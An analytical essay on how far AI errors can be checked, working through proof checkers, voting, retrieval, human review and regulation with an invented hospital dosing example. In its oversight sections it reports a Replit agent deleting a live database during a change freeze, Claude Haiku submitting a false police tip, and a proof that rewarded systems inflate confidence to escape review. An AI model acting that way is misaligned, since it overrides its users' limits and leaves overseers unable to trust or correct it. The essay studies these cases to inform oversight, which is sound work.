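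Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they are concerned about the written proof, which other mathematicians will learn from and build on.

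They also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and call the task harder than the halting problem. Their example is a text that defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution. If no such n exists, the definition is meaningless, but Lean can still accept a proof about it because Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. No program can determine, for all such equations, whether n exists. This theorem has the same limit as the others, because it covers every possible text and gives no error rate for real ones, whose authors usually know that the numbers they define exist. The mismatches in actual proofs are better evidence that the problem matters.

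A checker can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean handled text, which made a nonsensical proof appear to have been checked. The fault was outside the kernel, the core of the program that verifies proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Buzzard mentions a separate bug that could make Lean accept a proof of something false.

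DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that large numbers of unread proofs pollute mathematics. This objection is serious for people who want to understand why a theorem is true. The buyer of a payment service with a machine-checked refund limit doesn't need that understanding, but somebody must have read the formal version of the limit and confirmed that it is $500 a day and not $500 a customer.

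### Long tasks and voting

Some tasks have no check on the final result, and their errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and a single error ruins the result, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

Reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, the disc-moving puzzle that Sikka and Sikka cite. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

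A separate run of the model handled each move. Each run received the overall strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. It did not receive the long history of earlier moves, which tends to make a model's answers less reliable. In tests before the full run, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew.

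They also had the model answer each question several times and accepted an answer only when it led every other by three votes. To see how well this works, suppose the answers are independent, each has a 99% chance of being right, and the required lead is four votes. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. Now the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has four more right votes than wrong ones and the second has four more wrong than right, so the second is less likely by a factor of 99⁴, or about 96 million. This is true of every such pair, so the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps. In general, with a lead of k votes and a probability p of a right answer, the right answer wins with probability

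1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A task with a million steps would then have about a 99% chance of finishing without an error. Reaching a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four answers per step on average, and raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer.

This disproves the idea that small error rates must ruin every long task, but the puzzle is an unusually favourable case. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and each move had a single correct answer that was easy to compare between runs. A short program can also solve the puzzle perfectly. The researchers distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and leave devising plans largely to future work. An agent planning a hospital's move to a new building would have to work out the steps itself, and two good answers about what to do next might have no words in common, which would make them harder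 to compare.

### When the votes share a mistake

The figure of 1 in 100 million holds only if errors are independent. Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes, but not a mistake it makes every time.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for such repeated errors by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Without further precautions, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independence would predict. Many of these errors came in answers that were very long or in the wrong format, so the system discarded such answers and asked the model again.

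Errors seem to repeat much more often on questions of fact. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, which made a model abstain if its two answers differed, only reduced Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers from 30% to 20% of questions. If errors were independent, both answers would have been wrong on only 9% of questions, and the two wrong answers would often have differed. Each of the other three models still made about a third of its errors.

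A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Bastounis and colleagues describe a discouraging example from spring 2026, when Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AIs did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who examined the translations judged none accurate. In *Beyond Compilation*, a two-stage review that began with an AI model missed about one in six of the errors people had confirmed.

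The audits by Browning and colleagues are more encouraging because AI models found mistakes that careful human reviewers had missed. A checker may be most useful when it differs greatly from whoever did the work, but these cases differ in too many other ways to establish that.

The invented hospital makes 100 errors a day. Suppose 20 of them come from an outdated dose that was common in the training text. The system gives that dose every time, so voting can't reduce the error rate below 20 in 10,000, whatever lead the hospital requires. Models from other companies may have learned the same outdated dose. If two models are each wrong on 1% of queries and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 in 10,000. Before relying on that figure, the hospital should give both models the same graded queries and count how often both are wrong.

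### Giving the model a smaller job

The hospital can give the model better information through *retrieval*. The system searches a trusted collection, here the hospital's formulary, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. If the formulary is up to date, this could correct the 20 outdated doses that voting can't.

Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong passage or because the model misreads the right one. The hospital can require the model to quote the passage it relied on, and a simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear exactly in the formulary. But if a nurse asks about a child and the system accurately quotes the adult dose, the quotation still passes, much as Lean accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The hospital would have to measure how often such errors occur.

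The hospital can also limit the model to a fixed list of answers, such as the formulary's entries for medicine, dose and frequency. The model then can't invent a medicine or garble a unit, but it can still choose the wrong entry. A fixed list makes voting practical because a program can easily check whether two answers agree.

A rule-based limit checks the answer after the model has given it. For example, if a hypothetical medicine has a permitted dose of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, a dose-range check allows 200 to 300 mg for a child who weighs 20 kg and blocks 2,000 mg. But it also allows 300 mg for a child of that weight who needs much less because their kidneys are failing, and 250 mg for one who needs a different medicine.

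The check can also repeat the model's mistake. Suppose somebody weighs the child in pounds and enters 44 as the weight in kilograms. The model recommends 440 mg, and the check accepts this overdose because it calculates a range of 440 to 660 mg from the same wrong weight. A check that compared the weight with the child's age might catch the error.

These measures work best together because they catch different errors. Suppose that 40 of the hospital's 100 daily errors are occasional slips that voting removes, 20 are outdated doses that retrieval corrects, and 15 are doses outside the permitted range that a checker rejects. That leaves 25 errors a day, or 1 in 400 answers, and these are the ones that look most like correct answers.

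### Tasks with and without a cheap check

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But if a model proposes a group, a program can quickly check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs.

Many useful tasks have no such check, or have one that covers only part of the answer.

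| Task | Cheap check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Find 300 mutual friends | Look up every pair | Whether a larger group exists |
| Find a short delivery route | Add up the distances | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Write a program | Run it on test cases | Whether it fails on other inputs |
| Calculate a dose by weight | Repeat the calculation | Whether the weight and the rule are right for this patient |
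| Diagnose an illness | Usually none | Most of the answer |
| Give personal advice or recommend a policy | None for the recommendation itself | Nearly everything that matters |

A wrong diagnosis may show up only after weeks of treatment, or never, since many patients recover anyway. Advice about whether to have an operation depends on how the patient weighs pain now against risk later. A city that introduces a new traffic policy never sees what would have happened under the old one. In such cases a second opinion is often the only check available, and it is hard to measure how often it misses errors.

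AI's record in mathematics is weak evidence about how reliable it will be in a clinic. A system that fails on nine problems in ten can still advance mathematics because a checker can reject its failed proofs, but a clinic has no comparable way to reject wrong diagnoses.

Splitting up a task can help somewhat. A program can confirm that a diagnostic system copied the blood results correctly and that the medicines it suggests have no listed interactions. For an agent that acts directly, a monitor can also block actions listed as harmful. But there is still no easy way to check the diagnosis itself.

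## What human oversight can and cannot add

When no program can check an answer efficiently, the usual proposal is that a person should check it. The proof by Xu and colleagues that models must err doesn't support the conclusion that humans must check the models' answers, because the proof applies equally to a reviewer who follows a procedure.

### A reviewer who follows a procedure

The central theorem of Xu and colleagues covers every function that a program can compute, even when a person carries out the steps. Suppose a pharmacist checks each dose by finding the medicine in the formulary, multiplying by body weight and comparing the result with the model's answer. A program could follow the same steps, so the theorem covers the pharmacist, both alone and working with the model. If the model answers 4 and the pharmacist changes this to 5, the proof defines the correct answer as 6.

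Nobody has settled whether human judgement is computable. If it isn't, the theorem's guarantee of error doesn't apply to human reviewers, but that doesn't make them any more accurate. A coin toss doesn't follow a computable rule either, and a reviewer who approved doses by tossing a coin would be useless.

The theorem's exemption for outside information applies to a pharmacist who asks the ward what a patient weighs, but it applies equally to a program connected to the ward's scales, so the proof alone gives no reason to prefer a person to a program.

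Xu and colleagues make a separate argument for human oversight. They call the role of humans "paramount" because human values are "arguably more complex than validity", and they think safety-critical decisions usually need empathy and ethical judgement that may be impossible to compute. They assume this rather than prove it. It may be true of the decision to stop treating a dying patient, but it has little to do with whether 300 mg is the right dose for a 20 kg child.

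One better reason to involve a pharmacist is that they may have extra information. A pharmacist who has seen a five-year-old would probably notice that a recorded weight of 44 kg is wrong, which a dose-range check can't do. A pharmacist may also make different mistakes from the model, which makes a second opinion worth having. And a hospital can give a pharmacist the authority to refuse a dose and hold that person responsible for the decision. The hospital can grant this authority by rule, but it has to measure how much the pharmacist's information and judgement add.

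### Is human judgement structurally required?

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor cannot always tell whether an AI system has kept to its goal if it reads only the system's internal record, meaning every input, output and log that the system can read. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. The monitor must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. In the paper's example, an invented scientific reference can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature can settle whether the cited work exists.

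Li and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every system, whether it will keep to its goal forever. This proof also relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, using systems that simulate a program and switch goals if the program stops. They conclude that checks must continue while a system runs, and that missing information must come from outside at points they call anchors.

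Neither result is specifically about people. A person who reads only the record is in the same position as the monitor, while a program that searches a library catalogue can spot the invented reference. Li and colleagues largely accept this. They allow machines to do the checking once somebody has validated the method, and they expect tasks with mechanically checkable outputs to need almost no outside input while the system runs. In their view, only people and institutions have the authority to set and revise a system's goals. This follows almost by definition, since they consider only AI systems that serve human purposes.

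Somebody at the hospital still has to decide which doses are acceptable and how much worse a wrong dose is than a late one. But that doesn't mean a person must look at each of the 10,000 daily answers, and accountability doesn't require it either. Li and colleagues cite an Air Canada case in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The airline had to answer for the message whether or not an employee had checked it.

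### Why a detector needs examples of errors

One formal result favours human input. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a program can learn to tell if a language model hallucinates. The program receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer is always correct.

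Suppose, for example, that the statements concern doses of one medicine in whole milligrams. Either every dose is safe, or there is a ceiling above which no dose is safe. The detector receives only examples of safe doses, and the model recommends every dose. The model makes no errors if there is no ceiling, but many if the ceiling is 30 mg.

Suppose the detector is shown no safe dose above 30 mg for a very long time. It must eventually report that the model errs, or it would be wrong if the ceiling is 30 mg. Then a safe dose of 31 mg appears, followed by another long period with nothing higher, and so on. If there is no ceiling, this sequence makes the detector repeatedly return to the wrong verdict.

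A single labelled error would be enough to show that a model errs. If a pharmacist marks 31 mg as unsafe, the detector checks whether the model recommends 31 mg and, if it does, reports an error. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for any numbered list of possible truths, however long, provided that every statement eventually appears with a correct label. With true statements alone, detection is possible only if a learner could work out from them exactly which set of truths applies, and no learner can do this for most collections of possible truths.

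The paper's illustration of an impossible case seems to be mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. In the illustration, the true statements are the multiples of an unknown whole number. A learner can find that number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far, so detection is possible.

The result bears more on how to train a checker than on who should review answers. The detector determines only whether the model *ever* hallucinates, not which answers are wrong, and the hospital already knows that the model sometimes hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. A laboratory test or a proof checker could supply the labels instead of people, but often only an expert can tell that a dose is wrong. In those cases, the theorem gives the hospital a reason to have its pharmacists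 record the errors they correct, so that it can train a checker on them.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers miss some errors and also change some right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a pharmacist reviews all 10,000 daily answers at the invented hospital, corrects 60 of the 100 wrong ones, and wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 right ones, or 99. That leaves 40 + 99 = 139 errors a day, compared with 100 without the review.

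Suppose instead that the system flags 500 answers as doubtful, including 80 of the 100 errors. A pharmacist who reviews only the flagged answers corrects 60% of the 80 errors, or 48, and wrongly overturns 1% of the 420 correct answers, or about 4. About 56 errors remain, made up of 32 that the pharmacist missed, 20 that the system didn't flag and 4 that the pharmacist introduced.

To find the break-even point, let e be the share of errors among the reviewed answers, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Per reviewed answer, the review removes c × e errors and adds f × (1 − e). It therefore lowers the number of errors when

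c × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently e > f/(c + f).

With c at 60% and f at 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%.

| What the pharmacist reviews | Error rate before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left in all 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 answers | 1% | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| The 500 flagged answers | 16% | 48 | 4 | 56 |
| 500 answers chosen at random | 1% | 3 | 5 | 102 |
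| Only the 9,500 unflagged answers | 0.2% | 12 | 95 | 183 |

The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the system were wrong only once in 10,000 answers, a pharmacist who caught 60% of the errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1 in 17,000 right answers to do any good.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, however. Suppose the errors the pharmacist corrects are ten times as harmful as the ones the pharmacist adds, perhaps because the corrected errors are large overdoses and the added ones are slightly low doses. The break-even rate then falls to about 0.17%, and reviewing everything is worthwhile even though it leaves 139 errors.

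The result also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the human as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. In *trivial monitoring*, the human can only let the program proceed or stop it, like a driver who accepts or rejects a single proposed route. In an *endpoint action*, the human makes the last decision, like a driver who chooses among several routes. In an *involved interaction*, the program and the human pass the work back and forth.

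Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, and that trivial monitoring may be especially prone to fatigue and undue trust in the machine. But a pharmacist who can only stop an answer can't introduce a wrong dose. With the same figures, the hospital would have 40 errors, and somebody would still have to answer the 159 stopped queries.

Another option is to have a second pharmacist check the 159 answers a colleague wants to change. If the second pharmacist approves 54 of the 60 good changes and 5 of the 99 bad ones, 51 errors remain. This is slightly better than reviewing only the flagged answers, but reading all 10,000 still takes about 83 hours of pharmacist time a day.

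### Whether the right cases get flagged

Reviewing only flagged answers saves most of that time, but it works only if the flags are reliable. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can make them unreliable. The proof applies to a system that reports its confidence and may act alone when that reported confidence is above a threshold. Its training rewards both accurate confidence and acting alone.

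Under a standard scoring rule, a system that reports confidence r when its true chance of success is p receives a penalty of w × (r − p)², where w is the weight on accuracy. Suppose the system can act without human review if it reports at least 95% confidence, and its true chance of success is 85%. The penalty for reporting 95% is w × 0.1², or 0.01w. If the reward for acting alone is greater than that, training favours the exaggerated report. The penalty for exaggerating is smallest when the true chance is just below the threshold, so these cases are the most likely to escape review.

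The theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets no reward for acting alone. Lovén and colleagues identify separating roles as one remedy. In the hospital, a program that gets no reward for acting alone could assign the flags.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The figure of 60% for errors caught is invented, and a real reviewer may do much worse after seeing the machine's answer. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures suggest that experience reduces automation bias without removing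 it, but they don't carry over to a real clinic, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

Training doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

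Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For doctors given flawed advice in half of their cases, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. The drop in the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large as the overall drop.

Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't establish whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong advice from AI made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and that the machine's explanations don't reliably help.

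Other results are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors' accuracy held steady when a model gave them wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing the doctor. A classifier could hardly tell their doctors' notes from other doctors' notes, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though not that they would have caught a wrong one.

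Good warnings seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Much of the improvement may have come from the second opinion that the extra models supplied.

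### When the person is worse than the machine

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can easily do harm. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

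On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding AI improved people's performance where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people reduced the AI's performance where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one study, an AI spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so adding people raised the errors per hundred reviews from 27 to 31. When the same study tested bird identification, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

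These experiments used older AI systems, and the balance has probably shifted since. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Today's models are much stronger, so a doctor's corrections may do more harm than good on many written cases. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same information, but a doctor on a ward can also examine the patient.

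The method of combining human and AI answers also matters. In most of the experiments, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, points out that statistical combinations of *independent* human and AI judgements do outperform either alone.

The hospital could have a pharmacist answer each query before seeing the system's answer. Suppose the pharmacist is wrong on 2% of queries, the system is wrong on 1%, and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong on only 2 of the 10,000 daily queries. They would disagree on about 300, which a third person would have to settle. Answering every query twice would defeat the purpose of the system, but the hospital could do it for queries about the most dangerous medicines.

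### Can a reader see that an answer is wrong?

Wrong answers can look much like right ones, which makes a reviewer's job harder. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, studied 3,019 short answers that Apple's small on-device language model had given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features that a reader could see, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

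Asking the model the same question five times was much more informative. Ranking answers by how well they agreed placed a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time on factual questions and 79% on maths problems. A pharmacist can do better than the classifier by using knowledge of medicines, which measures of length and tone don't capture. But the study suggests that a reviewer without such knowledge, or without time to look things up, will learn little from how an answer reads.

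In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for warning signs inside the models instead. Two of the three small models he could test gave no signal before a wrong answer. The third gave one 57 tokens before it committed to the answer, but only 34% of the time when its words were chosen partly at random. Ruddell, who works for the company SnailSafe.ai, describes the evidence as preliminary. Readers would need special software to see these internal signals.

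Invented citations are a good test of human review because a reader can't recognise them from the text but can check them in a minute. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist. They also describe a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication became publicly known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

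Lawyers have made the same mistake in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such cases. Its count can't give an error rate because it omits inventions that lawyers removed before filing and those nobody has noticed. But each case shows that a qualified person with a professional duty to check a document can still sign it without checking.

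### Review before an action, and discovery after it

A person can prevent harm from an error only by finding it in time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal.

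People eventually found the error, which was a form of human oversight, but too late to stop the tip. They could still prevent further incidents, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Requiring a person to approve each form before the model submitted it might have kept the tip from reaching the police, but only if the reviewer had noticed that the tip was false, or at least that the website was real.

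The hospital's random checks of 100 answers a day have the same limit. They measure the error rate well but find only about one of the 100 daily errors, perhaps after the patient has taken the medicine.

For tasks with many steps, Li and colleagues calculate how often somebody should check. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were right, then all the steps in a stretch of length L are right with probability at least pᴸ. With p at 95%, a stretch can be 13 steps long before this guarantee falls below one half. A task of 100 steps then needs k = 8 checkpoints. If a checkpoint repairs a faulty stretch with probability q, the chance that at least one leaves a mistake is at most

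1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ) × q]ᵏ.

This is 3.8% when q is 99%, but about 82% when q is 60%, the hospital's figure, so frequent checks by a mediocre reviewer guarantee very little.

A single check at the end, with q at 99%, would reduce the limit to about 1%, because the reviewer has only one chance to miss something. But it comes too late to prevent an irreversible step. Li and colleagues mention that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without authorisation while its users had frozen all changes. They recommend a check before each serious irreversible action. For an agent, the software can enforce this check as a rule, and a person decides only whether to make an exception.

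### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Li and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

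This is a sensible list of what a reviewer needs, but it includes no measure of whether the review works. A hospital could give its pharmacists a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still have 139 errors instead of 100. Chiodo and colleagues criticise the article for treating human involvement too simply, since it doesn't distinguish between a person who can only stop a system and one who shapes its answer.

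In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies justify faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to show that evidence supports its proposed oversight before it adopts an algorithm.

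*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, calls a similar error the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates. One such problem is boredom. JOLT Digest describes an airline crew so disengaged while the autopilot was flying that they couldn't recover when it switched off. It also warns that a nominal overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure that no one in that position could have prevented.

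Green's objection puts the burden of proof on those who rely on human oversight. A hospital that relies on pharmacists to catch errors should have evidence that they do, just as it should have evidence of the system's error rate. The objection doesn't show that oversight never works, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that better design can improve it.

### Testing whether review lowers the residual error

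The hospital can estimate c and f, which determine the break-even error rate, by mixing answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the pharmacists' queue, while making sure that none of them reaches a ward. Suppose over a month the pharmacists see 100 planted errors and correct 60, and see 3,000 planted right answers and overturn 30. Then c is probably between 50% and 70%, and f between 0.7% and 1.4%. The break-even error rate is therefore between about 1% and 2.7%, and review is likely to reduce errors in any group of answers with an error rate above that range. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because pharmacists who expect an error every few minutes will look harder than usual.

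Review is more likely to pass this test if the pharmacists can see the patient's record and the formulary, and have few enough cases that they have time to look things up. It also helps if they write down their own answer before seeing the system's, and ask a colleague before overturning the system's answer. They must finish the review before anyone acts on the answer, and have the authority to hold it back until then. If the measured figures still fall short, the hospital can have its pharmacists review fewer answers, or let them block a doubtful answer but not replace it.

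## Setting the tolerated error and deciding whether to deploy

If the invented hospital's pharmacists review only the 500 answers the system flags, about 56 wrong answers still reach the wards each day. A director who has promised "no dosing errors" can't approve that. The promise would also rule out running the hospital without the system, because doctors and pharmacists get doses wrong too. The hospital needs a requirement that is achievable and that somebody can check.

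### From "never" to a number

Amer and colleagues advise against rules of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on what a text means or causes. They instead recommend rules that set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and against a stated adversary, and that name who reviews the failures. This advice is not part of their theorem, which leaves policy writers to choose which errors to tolerate.

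The hospital's version might look like this.

| Part of the requirement | The hospital's wording |
|---|---|
| Tolerated error | After review, at most 60 wrong answers in 10,000, of which at most 2 could kill or permanently injure a patient |
| Use | Dose queries that nurses type on the existing wards |
| Adversary | None, because the system reads no text from outside the hospital |
| Review of failures | The chief pharmacist examines each serious error within a day of the report and may switch the system off |

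The requirement stops applying if the hospital opens a newborn unit. If the system starts to read letters from outside, the hospital has to specify what attackers can send and how many attempts they can make.

Amer and colleagues also put three questions to anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction on one. One is "What, precisely, is being assured?" To answer it, the proposer has to separate what has been proved, what has been measured and what is only expected. In the hospital, a programmer can prove that the software blocks every dose above a fixed limit, but the figure of 56 errors has to come from measurement. It is only an expectation that the system will do equally well next winter.

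The second question is whether the filter might withhold answers that people need. People who agree to use a filtered system can't see what it has withheld, so their agreement doesn't show that they could do without it. Amer and colleagues give the example of a research tool that withholds a legitimate hypothesis needed to find a remedy. They don't report that any filter has done this, but the possibility is a good reason for the hospital to grade a sample of blocked answers as well as released ones.

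Finally, they ask who can question and repair the system. They want people to be able to contest refusals as well as released answers, and they want someone to have the authority to revise or suspend the arrangement. They don't think having a person approve each answer is enough.

This advice doesn't tell the hospital which number to write down, but other industries have had to choose such numbers for a long time.

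### How existing rules choose a number

Aviation regulators limit how often each type of aircraft system failure may occur, and the limits are stricter for failures with worse consequences. A catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and once in 100,000 for a major one, which makes the crew's work much harder.

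Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident rates. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each one. They also required that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

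They require a software development process that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, but they don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate a failure rate for the software. This fits Butler and Finelli's finding that no feasible test could demonstrate such low rates.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also lets engineers calculate how often a safety device may fail from the harm they will tolerate. Suppose a tank overheats about once in ten years, and its owner tolerates an explosion at most once in 10,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times the tank overheats. The standard groups such devices into four levels by failure rate, from between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the lowest level to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the highest.

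The EU AI Act takes the same approach but sets no numbers. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and to test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", resistance to faults and attackers, and a statement of the system's accuracy in its instructions. Neither article requires zero error, so a proof that every model errs somewhere doesn't make compliance impossible.

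These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring and recruitment in the first group and medical devices, which would probably include a dose system, in the second. Developers who follow the official standards can presume they comply with the Act, but by October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. For now, a hospital that wants a numerical limit on error has to set its own.

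### Working the decision for the hospital

The obvious benchmark is what happens without the system. Suppose nurses and junior doctors now look up doses themselves and phone the pharmacy when they are unsure, and an audit finds 90 errors in 10,000 doses. The hospital classes an error as minor if it does no lasting harm, moderate if it requires extra treatment or monitoring, and serious if it could kill or permanently injure the patient. To compare totals, it counts a moderate error as 10 minor ones and a serious error as 300 minor ones.

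All figures in the table are invented. The last two columns show two ways in which the 56 remaining errors might divide.

| Errors a day | Present practice | System, case A | System, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (weight 1) | 70 | 44 | 43 |
| Moderate (weight 10) | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| Serious (weight 300) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | 90 | 56 | 56 |
| Weighted harm | 850 | 454 | 1,043 |

In case A the system makes fewer errors of every kind, so the hospital should deploy it whatever weight each kind is given. The system would still make one serious error a day, or 365 a year, but current practice produces 730.

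In case B the total number of errors is the same, but the hospital should refuse to deploy the system. Compared with present practice, the system avoids 27 minor and 8 moderate errors, together equivalent to 107 minor errors, but adds one serious error. Anyone who thinks a serious error is worse than 107 minor ones should keep the present arrangement. An overall error rate is a poor basis for this decision, because moving two of the 56 errors into the serious category reversed it without changing the total.

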